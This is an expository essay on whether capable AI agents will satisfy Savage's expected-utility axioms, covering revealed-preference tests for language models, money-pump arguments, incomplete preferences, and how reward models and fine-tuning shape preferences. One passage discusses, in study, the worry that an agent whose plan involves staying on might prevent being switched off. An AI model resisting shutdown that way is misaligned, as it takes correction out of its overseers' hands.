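These purchases do not form a cycle. The agent could have afforded the first portfolio when it bought the second, so it prefers the second. But the second would have cost $13 at the first set of prices, and the agent had only $8. So some utility function over portfolios fits both purchases.

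Yet the two purchases do not fit SEU with a concave utility function, under which an extra dollar is never worth more when the agent is richer. In the first purchase, the agent was willing to pay twice as much for a claim on state 1 as for a claim on state 2. It would already be richer in state 1, so an extra dollar there cannot be worth more to it than an extra dollar in state 2. It must therefore think state 1 at least twice as likely as state 2. By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that it thinks state 2 at least twice as likely as state 1, and no single probability fits both purchases.

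Echenique and Saito's condition generalises this argument. If utility is smooth and the agent buys some claims on every state, its best portfolio satisfies

*P*(*s*) × *u*′(*x*) = *λ* × *p*

for each state *s*, where *p* is the price of a claim on that state, *x* is the number of claims bought, *u*′(*x*) is the value of an extra dollar to an agent that has *x*, and *λ* is the value of a slightly larger budget in that purchase. An observer sees only *p* and *x*. The other three quantities can be dealt with as follows:

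1. Make a list of pairs of payoffs, each with a larger payoff on the left and a smaller one on the right. A pair may combine different states or different purchases.
2. Make sure that each state appears on the left as often as on the right. The probabilities then cancel.
3. Make sure that each purchase appears on the left as often as on the right. The values of *λ* then cancel.
4. For each pair, divide the price on the left by the price on the right, and multiply the results. With concave utility, *u*′ is never higher for the larger payoff, so the product cannot exceed 1.

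In the example, the pairs are (3, 2) from the first purchase and (5, 4) from the second. State 1 appears once on the left, with the payoff of 3, and once on the right, with the payoff of 4. State 2 and each purchase also appear once on each side. The product is 2/1 × 2/1 = 4, above the limit.

Echenique and Saito proved that some probability function and concave utility function fit every purchase if and only if no balanced list has a product above 1. They call this condition the strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility. A computer can check it efficiently, even though lists can be any length. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the computer only has to check whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution.

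The condition can also help locate the source of a failure. Requiring every pair to compare payoffs in the same state gives a weaker test, which an agent passes exactly when its purchases fit a separate concave utility function for each state. The purchases above pass this test because, for example, an extra dollar in state 1 might be worth 2 to the agent when it has $3 there and only 0.5 when it has $4, while an extra dollar in state 2 is always worth 1. The purchases therefore conflict with the combination of one probability function and one utility function for all states. Echenique and Saito connect this kind of violation with P4.

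In another of their examples, the agent buys two claims on each state at prices of $1 and $2, and then eight claims on state 1 and none on state 2 when both cost $1. These purchases also fail the weaker test, with a product of 2. But they are consistent with a risk-averse agent that thinks the two states are equally likely and ranks portfolios by something other than expected utility. So an agent can have definite beliefs and still fail the test because of how it combines them with its values.

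A small experiment can fail to detect ambiguity aversion. Echenique and Saito proved that with two states and two purchases, maxmin expected utility, which allows for ambiguity aversion, fits exactly the same data as SEU if utility is concave in both models.

The test also applies only to sums of money, and it assumes that the agent is not risk-seeking and gives every state a positive probability. Passing it tells us much less about the agent than Savage's theorem would. If the agent had bought five claims on state 1 and four on state 2 in its second purchase, the two purchases would fit SEU, but the probability of state 1 could be anything from 2/3 up to just below 1.

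### Scores for language models

An exact condition does not distinguish a tiny mistake from a gross inconsistency. Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes scores that measure how far a model is from satisfying such conditions. The score for SEU relaxes the test by counting one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a number *e* between 0 and 1. The score *E* is the highest *e* at which the purchases pass.

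For the purchases in the example, *E* is 0.8. The violation requires both that 3 exceeds 2 and that 5 exceeds 4. At *e* = 0.8, the payoff of 5 shrinks to 4, so the second condition fails and the violation disappears. At any higher value, both conditions still hold. A model that satisfied the consistency condition exactly would score 1. The score changes gradually as the payoffs change, which makes it suitable for Andrews's further proposal to penalise inconsistency during training.

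Language models suit this kind of test because an experimenter can generate thousands of budget problems without needing an answer key. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each set of problems, since a cautious pensioner and a professional trader can reasonably make different purchases. The experimenter should also describe the same problem in several ways. If the model's purchases change with the wording, the inconsistency counts against it.

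In August 2026, Andrews wrote that no revealed-preference tests of SEU on language models appeared to exist. The experiments by Mazeika, Tak, Yamin and their colleagues tested parts of the theory, but none tested whether one probability function and one utility function could explain a model's purchases.

The closest precedent is an older, more limited study. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in four areas: risk, time, food, and sharing with others. They tested its choices for cycles and measured violations with the critical cost efficiency index, which is the largest fraction to which an analyst can shrink every budget so that no cycles remain. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in every area, higher than people in comparable experiments. But each problem involved only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets, which limited the opportunity for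 cycles to appear. A high score also does not imply that choices satisfy SEU. The two purchases in the example score a perfect 1 because they contain no cycle, although no single probability fits them.

A model can score perfectly on the SEU test while ignoring the description of the states. For example, if it always spends half its budget on each of two claims, its purchases will fit SEU exactly, because an agent that thinks the states equally likely and has logarithmic utility for money would do the same. To rule this out, an experimenter could give the model evidence that one state is more likely and check whether it buys more claims on that state. The purchases made with each body of evidence should score high, and the inferred probabilities should shift toward the state that the evidence favors.

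### How people score

People rarely pass exact tests of SEU. *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, by Echenique, Imai and Saito, found that most people's purchases fit some utility function. When prices changed, people adjusted their purchases in the direction SEU predicts, but their choices did not fully fit the theory. Maxmin expected utility did not explain those choices any better.

*Ever since Ellsberg* used an experiment with three states, in which 154 people divided budgets between claims. They knew that state 2 had a probability of 1/3 and that the other two states shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion, as in Ellsberg's urn. With three states, two purchases can reveal ambiguity aversion. The following numbers are invented, but they have the pattern that the paper describes:

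| | Prices for states 1, 2 and 3 | Claims bought on states 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First purchase | $1, $2, $4 | 3, 4, 1 |
| Second purchase | $4, $2, $1 | 1, 4, 3 |

In the first purchase, the person buys more claims on state 2 than on state 1, although claims on state 2 cost twice as much. With concave utility, this requires state 1 to be at most half as likely as state 2, so the probability of state 1 is at most 1/6. The second purchase puts the same limit on the probability of state 3. The two probabilities can then add up to at most 1/3, but the person knows that they add up to 2/3. A maxmin agent could make both purchases, for example if it thought the probability of each unknown state might be as low as 0.15. It would evaluate each purchase using 0.15 for the unknown state on which it had bought more claims.

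Only 20 of the 154 people made purchases that fitted any sensible utility function exactly, and none fitted expected utility exactly. The paper therefore scores each person by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove the violations. A score of 0.9 means that a person wasted up to about 10% of the budget through inconsistent choices. For expected utility, 28.6% of people scored above 0.9. The share rose to 68.2% when the analysis allowed any model that always favours a better chance of more money and uses a set of probabilities that treats the two unknown states alike. The main tests of expected utility assumed that people thought all three states equally likely, but allowing other probabilities did not materially improve the fit.

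A language model that failed the exact test would thus do no worse on it than any of these 154 people, so the useful comparison is between scores. But the human scores are computed by shrinking budgets, while Andrews's *E* is computed by shrinking payoffs, so 0.9 on one scale is not equivalent to 0.9 on the other. A fair comparison would require giving models and people the same budgets and scoring them the same way.

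## Whether avoiding exploitation requires the axioms

People violate the axioms and still run companies and prove theorems, so an agent can be capable without satisfying them. The usual reason for expecting advanced AI systems to satisfy them is that an agent whose preferences violate an axiom may be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. A very capable agent would presumably avoid this.

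### The argument from exploitation

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, applied this idea to systems that can improve themselves. In a talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he argued that self-improvement tends to remove irrationalities and vulnerabilities, whether a system starts as a neural network, a theorem-prover or anything else. He concluded that all such systems would converge on a small class of rational economic agents. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) traces the resulting design to von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

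Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He gave examples in which different kinds of inconsistency lead to a loss:

- Cyclic preferences: someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They have a slice of mushroom pizza and pay a cent to swap it for pineapple. They then swap pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, and end up with the slice they started with and a cent less.
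- Probabilities that add up to more than 1: someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They value a bet that pays 0.8 apples either way at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they give up a whole apple for it.
- Allais's pattern: someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether they get nothing or play one of the first two gambles, and a switch determines which one. Before the toss, they pay a cent to move the switch from the certain million to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lets them play, they pay another cent to move it back.

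An agent can suffer these losses even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky repeated Omohundro's example of a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Such a person will waste a lot of time on taxi rides between the three cities.

Yudkowsky conceded that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But if a machine is much more capable than we are, we may be unable to detect any inconsistencies it still has, and we might then do best to treat it as coherent. So the argument does not require capable agents to satisfy the axioms exactly.

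Bales (2023) reduces the argument to two premises in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. The first is that an agent that violates any axiom of expected utility can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. The second is that AI systems at least as cognitively capable as humans will not be exploitable in this way. If both are true, such systems will satisfy the axioms.

### What the theorems leave out

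In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem establishes the first premise. Savage's theorem links his axioms to expected utility, but it includes nothing about trades, losses or dominated choices. A choice is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Someone who rejects P1 can accept every line of Savage's proof. The same is true of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

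Yudkowsky thought the real argument for expected utility was the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald. That theorem concerns dominated choices, but Thornley pointed out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Yudkowsky was also more cautious than his essay's title suggests. In a footnote, he described his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

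Each axiom therefore needs its own argument. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) argues for four axioms that together imply expected utility for lotteries with known probabilities and finitely many possible outcomes.

| Axiom for lotteries | Closest axiom of Savage's | Other axioms the argument relies on | Gustafsson's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | P1 | none | compelling |
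| Transitivity | P1 | completeness | compelling |
| Independence | P2 | completeness, transitivity | compelling |
| Continuity | P6 | all three of the above | almost a money-pump argument |

If the argument for completeness fails, the arguments for the other three axioms lose a premise. None of these four axioms corresponds to Savage's P4, because the probabilities of the lotteries are given. Bets like Yudkowsky's coin are meant to show that an agent's own beliefs must obey the laws of probability. But this argument requires the agent to put a definite value on each bet, which an agent with incomplete preferences may not do.

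The argument for continuity does not show that violating it leads to a guaranteed loss. Bales describes an agent that will pay a cent to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also to avoid a 0.1% risk, a 0.001% risk and so on without end. The agent gets something it wants for its money each time, even if the payments look excessive. Bales concludes that his first premise is false, or at least unsupported. He suggests that we could still assume continuity as a simplification when modelling advanced AI, or use a theory that doesn't require it.

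### Cycles and foresight

Even the familiar argument against cyclic preferences needs some revision. The three engineers described earlier prefer, by majority vote, design A to B, B to C, and C to A. They start with design A, and A− is the same design after they have paid a small fee. The fee is so small that they still prefer A− to B, and they also prefer C to A−. A trader offers them C for A, then B for C, then A− for B.

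If the engineers consider each offer on its own, they accept all three and end up paying for the design they already had. If they know the offers in advance, they can reason backwards. They would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave them with A−. They prefer C to A−, so they accept the first offer, refuse the second, and lose nothing.

*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a different series of offers, the Upfront Money Pump, that defeats this kind of foresight:

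1. The engineers can take A− at once or wait.
2. If they wait, they can take B or wait again.
3. If they wait again, they choose between C and A.

At step 3 they would choose C. Step 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. Step 1 is then a choice between A− and B, so they take A−. They have paid for design A, although they could have kept it for free by waiting twice and then choosing it.

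The agent makes each of these choices because of a strict preference, so the case against cycles is strong. But having no cycles is a much weaker condition than P1, because an agent without cycles can still have preferential gaps.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

The coding agent that judges programs by two standards can't rank *Clear* against either *Fast* or *Fast+*, but it prefers *Fast+* to *Fast*. Suppose it has *Fast+* and knows that it will get two offers:

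1. It can exchange *Fast+* for *Clear*.
2. If it does, it can exchange *Clear* for *Fast*.

The agent has no preference between the two programs in either exchange, so it might accept both and end up with *Fast*, although it prefers *Fast+* and could have kept it.

In this pump, unlike the one for cycles, the agent can refuse either exchange without acting against its preferences. Thornley suggested a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down, which always avoids the loss. Under this policy, an agent that has given up *Fast+* refuses *Fast* and keeps *Clear*.

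Thornley argued that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows the offers in advance, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down *X* and must now choose between *Y* and *Z*. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences only if the agent preferred *Y* to *Z* but the policy ruled out *Y* for being worse than *X*. By transitivity, *Z* would then also be worse than *X*. The agent would have foreseen that both options were worse than *X*, so it would have kept *X*.

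If the agent does not know which offers are coming, it can still lose. But we can then attribute the loss to its ignorance, which can also cause an agent with complete preferences to lose.

Gustafsson admits that a pump that doesn't force the agent's choices is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up swapping *Clear* for *Fast+*. But he rejects policies like Thornley's. *Fast+* is no longer available by the second offer, and he regards its earlier availability as a sunk cost. In his view, only the options an agent can still reach should affect whether its choice is rational, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. Under this principle, taking *Fast* instead of *Clear* cannot be irrational.

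Gustafsson then argues that the first exchange must be the mistake. Accepting both offers is irrational, and an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later, so giving up *Fast+* is irrational even if the agent then keeps *Clear*. On this view, incomplete preferences make some apparently innocent exchanges irrational.

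If rationality requires separability, a rational agent cannot follow Thornley's policy. But the question about AI is what capable agents will do, and an agent that keeps track of the options it has turned down avoids the loss whether or not its policy is rational. Gustafsson's argument would support a prediction about capable agents only if they tended to ignore those options, and avoiding losses does not imply that they would. The policy does require memory, so a coding agent that starts a new session with no record of having given up *Fast+* cannot apply it.

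Separability matters for P2 as well. An agent that foresees the second offer in Yudkowsky's version of the Allais problem will not pay the first cent, so that pump fails as it stands. But the earlier ambiguity-averse agent would pay up to $10 not to hear whether the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is yellow. It could keep the same bet for free by listening and then refusing to exchange it, so the payment is a loss. An agent can avoid this loss if it can stick to a plan, but not if it always considers only the options still open. Gustafsson also rejects sticking to plans in this way. The case for P2 is therefore strongest for agents that cannot bind their later choices.

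### Pressure to fill the gaps

*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. In its main example, two people called John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
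| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they cannot rank anchovy against either topping. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness, and no utility function can represent it. *Fast+*, *Fast* and *Clear* have the same structure.

Suppose the pair start with mushroom half the time and with anchovy the other half. Someone offers them anchovy if they have mushroom, and pepperoni if they have anchovy. John vetoes the first exchange and David vetoes the second, so nothing changes. If both gave up their vetoes, they would end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. John's average utility would rise from 1.5 to 2, and David's from 2 to 2.5.

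Their agreement ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which completes their preferences. If they started with anchovy twice as often as with mushroom, David could give up his veto with probability 1/2. They would then have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that strongly incomplete preferences always allow an improvement of this kind and are therefore unstable in any agent that can make commitments.

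The argument works for agents that consider each offer in isolation but follow a policy that someone with foresight chose. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest that a designer or a training process might choose the policy. An agent that plans ahead does not need to complete its preferences. John and David could compare whole plans at the start and see that accepting both exchanges is better for each of them than refusing both. They could follow that plan without deciding how to rank anchovy in any other situation.

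Thornley added that even a designer with foresight may gain nothing by completing the agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent must pick *Fast* or *Clear*. Half the time, picking *Clear* would have led to an offer of *Fast+*, an improved version of *Fast*, and half the time, picking *Fast* would have led to an offer of *Clear+*, a similarly improved version of *Clear*. If the agent picks *Fast* with probability *p*, the chance that it ends up with a program when it could have had the improved version is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½. A fixed ranking of the two programs would not lower this chance. Completion can help only if some offers are more common than others and whoever shapes the agent can predict which.

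### Incomplete preferences without losses

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes Dynamic Strong Maximality, a general rule for avoiding losses. Roughly, the agent picks a plan that is not worse than any other available plan and was not worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. If the agent has *Fast+* and expects the two offers above, the rule excludes ending up with *Fast*. The rule also prevents missed gains. Suppose the agent starts with *Fast* and can exchange it for *Clear*, and then *Clear* for *Fast+*. An agent that traded only when it strictly preferred the new program would keep *Fast*. Petersen's rule excludes keeping *Fast* from the start because the agent can get *Fast+* by making both exchanges.

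Petersen proved that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, as long as their preferences contain no cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. The proof covers uncertain outcomes for agents that reconsider all available plans at each step, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. It needs no such restriction for agents that reason backwards from the end. Incomplete preferences therefore need not lead to losses in decisions the agent can foresee.

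Under uncertainty, an agent can make a subtler mistake. Suppose one option gives the coding agent *Fast+* if a fair coin lands heads and *Clear+* if it lands tails, while another gives it *Clear* on heads and *Fast* on tails. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must prefer the first option, because it offers the same chances of better programs. Choosing the second may still seem permissible, because however the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the programs the two options deliver.

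An agent can do so even if its preferences remain incomplete. If *Clear+* scores 5.2 for speed and 9.2 for maintenance, the first option averages 7.7 for speed and 6.7 for maintenance, and the second averages 7.5 and 6.5. An agent that compares these averages prefers the first option by both standards but still cannot rank *Fast* against *Clear*.

Another worry is that repeated choices might gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. Once the agent has turned down some options, the need to avoid anything worse may settle choices it would otherwise have left open. Petersen argues that this does not happen when the agent knows the possible choices in advance, because it is only carrying out a plan it picked freely. For example, if a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still does not prefer hay to water.

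When unexpected options appear, some gaps may close. But Petersen proved that if an agent's options fall into separate groups, with each option comparable to every other option in its group and to none outside it, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. This result doesn't cover the coding agent. Its options don't divide into separate groups, because a sufficiently improved *Fast* would beat *Clear* by both standards.

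In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. This matters because Thornley hoped to use preferential gaps to make agents that do not resist being shut down. Wentworth feared that an agent whose plan involved staying switched on might actively prevent anyone from switching it off. Petersen replied that an agent that picks one option today could pick another if it got the same choice again, and that Thornley's proposal places further conditions on the agent's choices.

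Both points seem right. Someone who watches an agent carry out a single plan may see nothing that conflicts with a complete ranking, but repeated choices could reveal that the agent has no such ranking. Petersen's theorems show that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without losing what it values, but avoiding such losses is not enough for safe behaviour.

### Whether anyone would run the pump

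Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and suspects that on this reading the argument for completeness succeeds. His main doubts concern the second premise, that advanced systems will avoid exploitation. A vulnerability does no harm unless someone exploits it, and to run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and be able to supply the goods. For example, traders who have none of a rare mineral can't exploit an agent's cyclic preferences over it.

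Satisfying the axioms also offers little protection against exploitation in the ordinary sense. Fraudsters rely on false information, employers on economic power, and well-informed investors on the ignorance of others. These methods work even on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences, so someone who wanted to exploit an AI system could use one of them instead of a money pump.

Bales then lists the drawbacks of becoming immune to money pumps. Developers could spend the same effort on other abilities, such as reasoning about finance. Maximising expected utility exactly also takes computation. An agent with inconsistent preferences might also have reasons not to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and its successor prefers A to C. The successor will spend resources to get A instead of C, even though the original agent prefers C.

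Bales also points out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the engineers', even though companies compete fiercely. This is weak evidence about individual agents, since a board may have good reasons to share power among its members. But it suggests that an organisation can have flawed preferences without suffering much. For example, a board that rarely reopens its decisions is hard to lead around the cycle.

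Losses without an exploiter, such as the taxi rides, are harder to dismiss, because an agent can incur them by acting on its preferences. But Bales argues that they justify immunity only to the sequences of choices that tend to arise naturally. He concludes that the risk of exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in common situations and where someone is likely to exploit them. This conclusion is much weaker than the original argument's, but it does not require a money pump for every axiom.

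### Dominated choices that the axioms allow

The argument from exploitation also assumes that satisfying the axioms protects an agent from dominated choices, which is false in Savage's own framework. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* shows that an agent can satisfy all seven axioms and still be indifferent between two acts when one is better in every state. The result is joint work with Jingni Yang.

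Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every set of states counts as an event. Let *g* improve on *f* in every state, by an amount worth 1/*n* in state *n*. For example, *g* is better by 1 in state 1, by 1/2 in state 2 and by 1/1,000 in state 1,000. The expected gain from choosing *g* is nevertheless zero:

1. In Savage's theorem, every event with a positive probability divides into two equally likely parts. A single state cannot be divided, so its probability must be zero.
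2. For any number *N*, the first *N* states together also have a probability of zero, because finitely many zeros add up to zero.
3. In every later state, the gain is less than 1/*N*. The expected gain is therefore at most 1/*N*.
4. This is true however large *N* is, so the expected gain is zero.

The agent is therefore indifferent between *f* and *g*. If it has *g*, the agent may trade it for *f*, even though it is certain to end up with something worse. The axioms guarantee only that *g* is at least as good as *f*.

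This example needs infinitely many consequences, with utilities that get closer and closer together. If *f* and *g* had only finitely many consequences, there would be a smallest gain, and the expected gain would be at least that large.

The post credits Wakker with proving in 1993 that Savage's axioms usually imply violations of strict stochastic dominance, which requires preferring acts that offer better chances of good consequences. It also credits Stinchcombe with a 1997 example, with countably many states, in which an agent is indifferent between two acts even though one is better in every state. The newer theorem shows that the problem affects every probability function that Savage's axioms can produce in this setting.

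When there are uncountably many states, as with infinite sequences of coin tosses, the proof needs an extra assumption from set theory, the axiom of constructibility, which roughly limits sets to those that can be built in stages by explicit definitions. It guarantees that some event with positive probability splits into a sequence of pieces that each have probability zero. An improvement worth 1/*n* on the *n*th piece then adds nothing to expected value, as before. *Savage Without Monotonicity* likewise separates the argument for countably many states from the one that relies on constructibility.

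Indifference between *f* and *g* does not create a money pump by itself, because the agent can always break the tie in favour of *g*. Thornley's policy for preferential gaps similarly uses a rule for choosing to prevent a loss that the preferences would allow.

But finite additivity can also make an agent lose money through trades it strictly prefers. In the earlier example, a number comes from one of two equally likely machines, and seeing any number makes the agent certain that it came from Machine 1. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the number came from Machine 2. Before seeing the number, the agent values the ticket at 50 cents, so it buys one for 49. After seeing the number, it considers the ticket worthless and sells it for a cent. It loses 48 cents whatever the number is. An agent that foresaw the resale would not buy the ticket, but if it already had one, it would pay up to 49 cents not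 to see the number.

The standard repair is to require countable additivity and to restrict events to a suitable smaller collection. Then, if an event with positive probability is split into a sequence of pieces, at least one piece must also have positive probability. An improvement on every piece therefore raises expected utility, and the agent prefers *g* to *f*. Savage wanted the theory to rank every function from states to consequences, and the repaired theory no longer does. This matters little for real machines, which choose among acts they can describe in finite terms. Still, an agent needs more than Savage's seven axioms to be safe from dominated choices.

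## What training does to an agent's preferences

An agent can avoid sure losses without satisfying Savage's axioms, so the threat of exploitation is only a weak reason to expect capable AI systems to satisfy them. Training might provide a stronger reason. It repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve some score, which could produce consistent preferences even if nobody tries to exploit the model. Whether it does depends on what developers score at each stage of training.

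A language model first learns to predict text, and it scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If 60% of writers who compare two program designs favour the first, a perfect predictor assigns a 60% probability to text favouring the first. If the writers' majority choices form a cycle, like those of the three engineers, the predictor does best by reproducing it. So this stage creates no pressure towards a single ranking of outcomes.

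### Reward on the training tasks and elsewhere

Reinforcement learning comes closer to Savage's theory. Suppose the coding agent earns a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. An optimal policy earns the highest possible average reward over the training tasks. On those tasks, an agent with such a policy submits the program most likely to pass, so it acts as an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the reward.

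But training does not constrain choices that never affect the score. If *Fast* and *Clear* both pass the tests, an optimal policy can choose either, and with a third passing program its choices could even form a cycle. Two policies can also act identically on every training task and differ everywhere else. A comment on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent in a platform game that learned to travel right instead of pursuing a coin. Both policies earn the same reward as long as the coin is at the right end of the level.

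Being optimal for some reward is a weak condition. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that any rule that assigns one action to each situation is optimal for a reward of +1 for following the rule and −1 for breaking it. A coding agent that runs tests out of habit therefore maximises a reward for running tests.

### Goals that a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly when this is true. It defines a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. It proves that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express a goal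 if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. Four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. It requires a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 for every step *t*, such that putting *t* in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(*t*). Utility then builds up one step at a time:

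*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*).

If γ(*t*) is always 1, the agent does not mind which of two equally likely histories begins with a delay, even if it much prefers one history to the other.

Some ordinary goals violate these axioms. Suppose a designer wants to save as many hours of computing as possible while keeping the expected number of outages at one or fewer. With invented numbers, the options are:

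| Plan | Hours saved | Expected outages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| even chance of A or C | 5 | 0.5 |
| even chance of B or C | 15 | 1 |

The designer prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But when each plan is mixed with C, both mixtures stay within the limit, and the designer prefers the one with B because it saves more hours. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constraint leads to preferences that violate continuity.

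A dislike of risk can violate the fifth axiom. In another example, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer scores plans by the average total minus a large enough multiple of its variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A reward based on the latest step alone cannot produce this plan, because the right choice depends on the step before. The designer can fix this by including the earlier reward in the record of the latest step.

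*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes the further restriction that a reward can encode only goals under which any two outcomes can be compared. Any two numbers can be compared, so a designer who cannot rank *Fast* against *Clear* cannot express that with a single reward.

These results are about what a designer can ask for, and they do not show that an agent adopts the goal behind the reward that trained it. They also take the probabilities of histories as given, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, so they are not evidence about whether the agent's beliefs are consistent.

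### A ranking fitted to people who disagree

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether an explanation is helpful, so developers also collect human comparisons. Raters see two answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score *r*. Under the commonly used Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers *x* to *y* is

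1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*))).

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a reward model in this way, but uses rules to generate the comparisons. For example, it makes some of the worse answers by cutting a sentence off halfway. These rules largely determine in advance which answer is better, whereas people's judgements may not fit any single ranking.

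Suppose three raters rank three answers the way the engineers ranked their designs, so that two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they compare each pair equally often, the reward model's best-fitting scores are all equal. The majority cycle becomes a three-way tie, and the model predicts an even split on every pair even though the raters split two to one.

If the raters instead compare A with B twice as often as they compare the other pairs, the best fit puts A about 0.27 above B, with C halfway between them. This ranks A above C and C above B, but a majority of raters prefers the opposite in each case. The raters' opinions have not changed, so the new ranking comes entirely from how often developers asked for each comparison. Scores always form a complete and transitive ranking, whether or not the raters' preferences do.

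### Why the trained model need not follow its reward

Developers next train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly because the reward model is unreliable for answers unlike those it learned from. If *π*(*y*) is the new probability of an answer *y* and *π*₀(*y*) is its starting probability, a standard objective is

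average of *r*(*y*) − β × average of ln(*π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*)),

where both averages are over the new model's answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(*r*(*y*)/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, that β is 1, and that the starting model gives the better answer 10% of the time. The optimal probability of the better answer is

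0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 0.23.

Even after perfect training, the model gives the worse answer about 77% of the time. A smaller penalty brings its choices closer to the reward model's ranking. It gives the better answer 45% of the time at β = 0.5 and almost always at β = 0.1.

The training objective conflicts with expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a random mixture of two options to both of them, because the mixture's expected utility lies between theirs. Under this objective, however, the optimal mixture of the two answers scores about 0.16, while always giving the better answer scores 1 − ln 10 ≈ −1.30 and always giving the worse one scores about −0.11.

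Habits of the starting model can also produce cycles. Let A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, with β = 1. Suppose the starting model is evenly split between A and B and between B and C, but chooses C over A 80% of the time, perhaps because of how people usually phrase that question. After optimal training, it chooses A over B 62% of the time, B over C 62% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, even though the rewards rank A above B and B above C.

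### Competence and accurate beliefs

The theoretical case for expecting capable agents to have consistent beliefs is stronger. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue given goals in an environment with finitely many states. It assumes that for every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It proves that the policy of any such agent determines an approximate model of the environment, which gives the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

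The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose the coding agent can run a command that publishes a program with a 70% chance of success. The experimenter asks it to run the command ten times, after either pressing L and then succeeding at most *k* times or pressing R and then succeeding more than *k* times. R offers the better chance when *k* is 6 or less, and L does when *k* is 7 or more, so an optimal agent switches from R to L at *k* = 7. This switch reveals a probability of about 0.7. Savage measured probabilities in much the same way, by finding where an agent switched between bets.

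For *n* greater than 1, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

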